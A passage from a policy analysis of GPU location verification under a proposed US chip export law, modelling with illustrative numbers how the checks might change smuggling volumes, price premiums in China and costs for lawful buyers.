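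The table uses the simple market model from the first section to show how these changes affect the premium. It assumes, with invented numbers, that verification adds $130,000 to the cost of diverting each server and creates a 30% chance that the buyer loses the use of it.

| Case | Price in China | Premium | Servers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | $750,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Higher diversion cost | $843,000 | 69% | 814 |
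| Risk of losing the server | $668,000 | 34% | 591 |
| Both | $751,000 | 50% | 355 |

The number of smuggled servers falls in every case, but the premium can rise, fall or stay the same. In the last row, verification stops almost two-thirds of the trade but the premium stays at 50%, so someone who followed only the price would conclude that the policy had no effect. In the row above, the falling premium is a sign that the policy is working.

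The premium can also fall while volume stays the same. Suppose some other bottleneck, such as access to suppliers, already limits the trade to 500 servers a month, which sell for $1 million each. Adding $130,000 to diversion costs changes neither price nor volume, because sellers can pay it from their scarcity rent. A 30% risk of losing the server lowers the price to $700,000, but sellers still make money and all 500 servers arrive. The two effects together stop the least profitable deals and reduce volume to 355. Verification might therefore have little visible effect on volume until it had used up the scarcity rent, which may be very large at late-2026 prices.

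The effect on buyers also depends on whether chips that fail the check lose any function. The current bill says it does not require a kill switch or geofencing, so a diverted server would normally keep running, and smuggled servers already come without Nvidia's support. Verification should therefore mostly raise sellers' costs, and a successful program would be more likely to push the premium up than down. That could change if Nvidia withheld important software from chips that failed the check, or if buyers feared that it would do so later.

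### Why large networks have an advantage

The cost of defeating a location check may be mostly fixed. Assuming a smuggling network spends $20 million on it, the cost of each server rises by $200,000 if the network diverts 100 servers, but by only $10,000 if it diverts 2,000. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the verification system itself would cost less than $1 million for developing the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers.

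Whether a trader could afford $20 million depends on the premium. In the summer of 2025, smugglers shared perhaps $98,000 per server after tax. At that margin, a network would have needed to divert at least 205 servers to recover the $20 million, even with no other costs. At a margin of $1.9 million, which is possible at late-2026 prices, it would need only 11. The check might therefore stop very few small traders now, though it would have stopped many in 2025.

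The next example combines the costs of sellers with the risk to buyers. All of its numbers are assumptions:

- The trader's costs and penalties are the same as in the earlier $3 million example: $1 million for the server, $100,000 for diversion and, if caught, loss of the server and a fine of twice the sale price.
- The chance of being caught is 10%. Verification raises it to 15% for traders who don't defeat the check.
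- Defeating the check costs a network $20 million and keeps the risk at 10%.
- The buyer would pay $2.5 million, ignoring tax, for a server that was certain to keep working.

| Trader | Lowest profitable price | Buyer's risk at which the trade stops |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | $1.57 million | 37% |
| Accepts the extra risk | $2 million | 20% |
| Defeats the check, 100 servers | $1.86 million | 26% |
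| Defeats the check, 2,000 servers | $1.59 million | 37% |

The last column shows how high the risk of losing use of the server must be before the buyer refuses to pay the trader's lowest price. At a 30% risk, the buyer would pay at most $1.75 million. The small network and the trader who accepts the extra risk can't sell at that price, but the large network can. With a US price of $550,000, the highest possible premium would fall from 355% to 218%. The trade would stop completely only if the buyer's risk rose to about 37%.

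If the buyer faced no risk, all three kinds of trader would stay in business. Verification would cut their profits but might not stop any servers from being smuggled, because the buyer would pay well above the minimum price each trader needed. This is partly because the risk would rise only modestly, from 10% to 15%. If alerts raised it to 25%, a trader who accepted the risk would need $4.4 million and could no longer sell, but the networks that defeated the check still could.

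Verification could thus leave fewer but larger smuggling networks. Small traders might also pay a larger network to defeat the check for them, and the fixed cost would then deter them much less. But larger networks are better targets for investigators, because breaking one up removes more supply. Nvidia could also make the cost recur by improving the check. If a network had to spend another $20 million after every 200 servers, the cost would never fall below $100,000 per server, however many it diverted.

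### Chips without the check

Chips that are already in China, or that cannot report their location, would become more attractive because they would not trigger an alert or carry the same risk of ceasing to work. In the example, a buyer would pay $2.5 million for a server without the check, 43% more than the $1.75 million they would pay for an otherwise identical one with a 30% chance of failure.

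Verification would raise the prices of older chips in particular, because it would make newer chips harder or riskier to get. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says only Blackwell chips and their successors, Vera Rubin, support the kind of signed reply that Fleet Intelligence uses. Avellar and Grunewald mention a simple working prototype of a timing check for the H100, so Nvidia may be able to extend the method to that chip. Prices of old chips can rise sharply when computing is scarce, as they did when A100s tripled in price in early 2026, and verification would add to such increases.

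The price difference between verified and unverified servers could help measure how much location verification worries buyers. Two servers of the same model, sold in Shenzhen on the same day, would face the same Chinese demand, taxes and worldwide shortage, so buyers would have little reason to pay more for the unverified one unless they thought the check could cause trouble. A growing difference would suggest that they took the check seriously, while a small one would suggest that they expected sellers to defeat it or saw no risk to themselves. The comparison would not measure how much verification raised sellers' costs, because the price of both servers would rise if fewer arrived.

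Traders would also have a reason to bring in unverified chips before a new rule took effect. The extra supply could temporarily lower the premium, but buyers might stock up at the same time, which would raise it. Prices from the months around the start of the rule would therefore be a poor guide to its lasting effect.

### Software updates and new hardware

A software update can reach chips that customers already own. It could take effect within months, but at first it would mainly cover owners who install it willingly. The owner of a diverted server has good reason not to install it, so an update would help most with chips that are still lawfully held but might be diverted later. Nvidia can require the software as a condition of future sales, but this gives little incentive to an owner who does not plan to buy again.

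Building location checks into new hardware would be slower. Suppose data centers outside the United States hold 1 million chips without the check and add 500,000 with it each year. After one year a third of their chips would have the check, and after two years half would. The share of smuggled chips with the check could rise faster, because smugglers mostly want the newest models. Once Nvidia put the check in every new chip, nearly all smuggled chips of that generation would have it, even if most older chips never reported their location.

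These speeds would probably affect prices too. A software requirement for existing B300s might affect the whole B300 market at once, as buyers and sellers reconsidered what each server was worth. A check built into the next generation would mainly affect that generation's price, but could also raise the price of the B300 as the last strong chip without it. An average premium across all models would hide this difference.

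### Security and suspicion of backdoors

Nvidia has publicly objected on security grounds, arguing in an August 2025 blog post that kill switches and backdoors (hidden ways into a system) would help hackers and hostile governments. An attacker who could disable chips remotely would put the hospitals, banks and laboratories that rely on them at risk.

The Center for AI Safety replies that a timing check needs neither. Unlike a backdoor, which is hidden, software for measuring delays can be open to inspection and controlled by the chip's owner. It could use the secure channels that Nvidia already uses to manage its chips. Nvidia has published the Fleet Intelligence software that runs on customers' servers, so outsiders can examine which data it collects.

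This is a good reply to the fear of a hidden kill switch, but the Center overstates the bill by saying it prohibits such vulnerabilities. The clause it quotes only limits what the law may require, so a manufacturer could still choose to add a kill switch. Fleet Intelligence also collects much more than a timing check needs. Power use and activity levels might reveal when a customer is training a large model, which some companies would prefer to keep secret. Regulators could address this concern by requiring only the signed reply and its delay.

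Giving the owner control makes the check weaker against a dishonest owner, who can turn it off. But the cryptographic key makes it hard for the owner to produce a valid signature for a chip that is no longer there. The check can work without a hidden mechanism that overrides the owner, as long as refusing to answer leads to an inspection or stops further sales.

Chinese officials are also suspicious. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing American calls for tracking functions in exported chips. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the defense bill, calling the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

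American supporters of the Act might welcome this suspicion about chips that the United States does not want China to have, because it lowers what Chinese buyers will pay even if no backdoor exists. But suspicion about chips that Nvidia may sell legally hurts Nvidia's business and gives Beijing another reason to favor Huawei. If the premium fell because buyers had switched to good Chinese chips, that would be a poor sign for the export controls, even if fewer Nvidia servers were reaching China.

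### False alarms and lawful buyers

Chips stop replying for many innocent reasons, including repairs, power failures and network faults. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, replacement alone would remove about 450 of the 100,000 chips under Fleet Intelligence from the system each year, or about nine a week.

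Most harmless reasons for chips to stop replying should be easy to tell apart from smuggling. A failed chip usually stops replying alone, whereas all eight chips in a diverted server stop together. A network fault can cut off a whole data center, but its chips start replying again once the fault is fixed. Investigators could wait until a group of chips has not replied for several days, then ask for an explanation before sending anyone. Waiting longer reduces false alarms but gives smugglers more time, so the best delay depends on how quickly they can move and resell a server.

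The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence for foreign neoclouds is better evidence that some form of tracking is feasible, but it does not show that tracking can stop a determined smuggler.

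The system itself would cost lawful buyers little. The highest estimate for the landmark network is $12.5 million a year. Spread over just 100,000 chips, that is $125 per chip, or $1,000 per eight-GPU server, less than 0.2% of the price of a $550,000 B300 server. With more chips, the cost per chip would be lower still, and Nvidia might not pass it on at all.

Approval delays could cost buyers far more than running a timing check. A server bought for $550,000 that would rent for $25,000 a month loses $75,000 in revenue if approval takes three extra months. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that honest customers there had already passed background checks and now faced another layer of compliance under the November export rule. He worried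 that the rules would vilify a whole region.

Verification might also shorten those delays. Rudometkin said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval. BIS could offer faster licenses to buyers whose chips report reliably and spend more time reviewing the others. Lawful buyers would then have a reason to install the software, so a refusal would be stronger grounds for suspicion. Small companies with poor internet connections or few technical staff might still struggle to comply, so BIS would need to accept another form of proof, such as an inspection.
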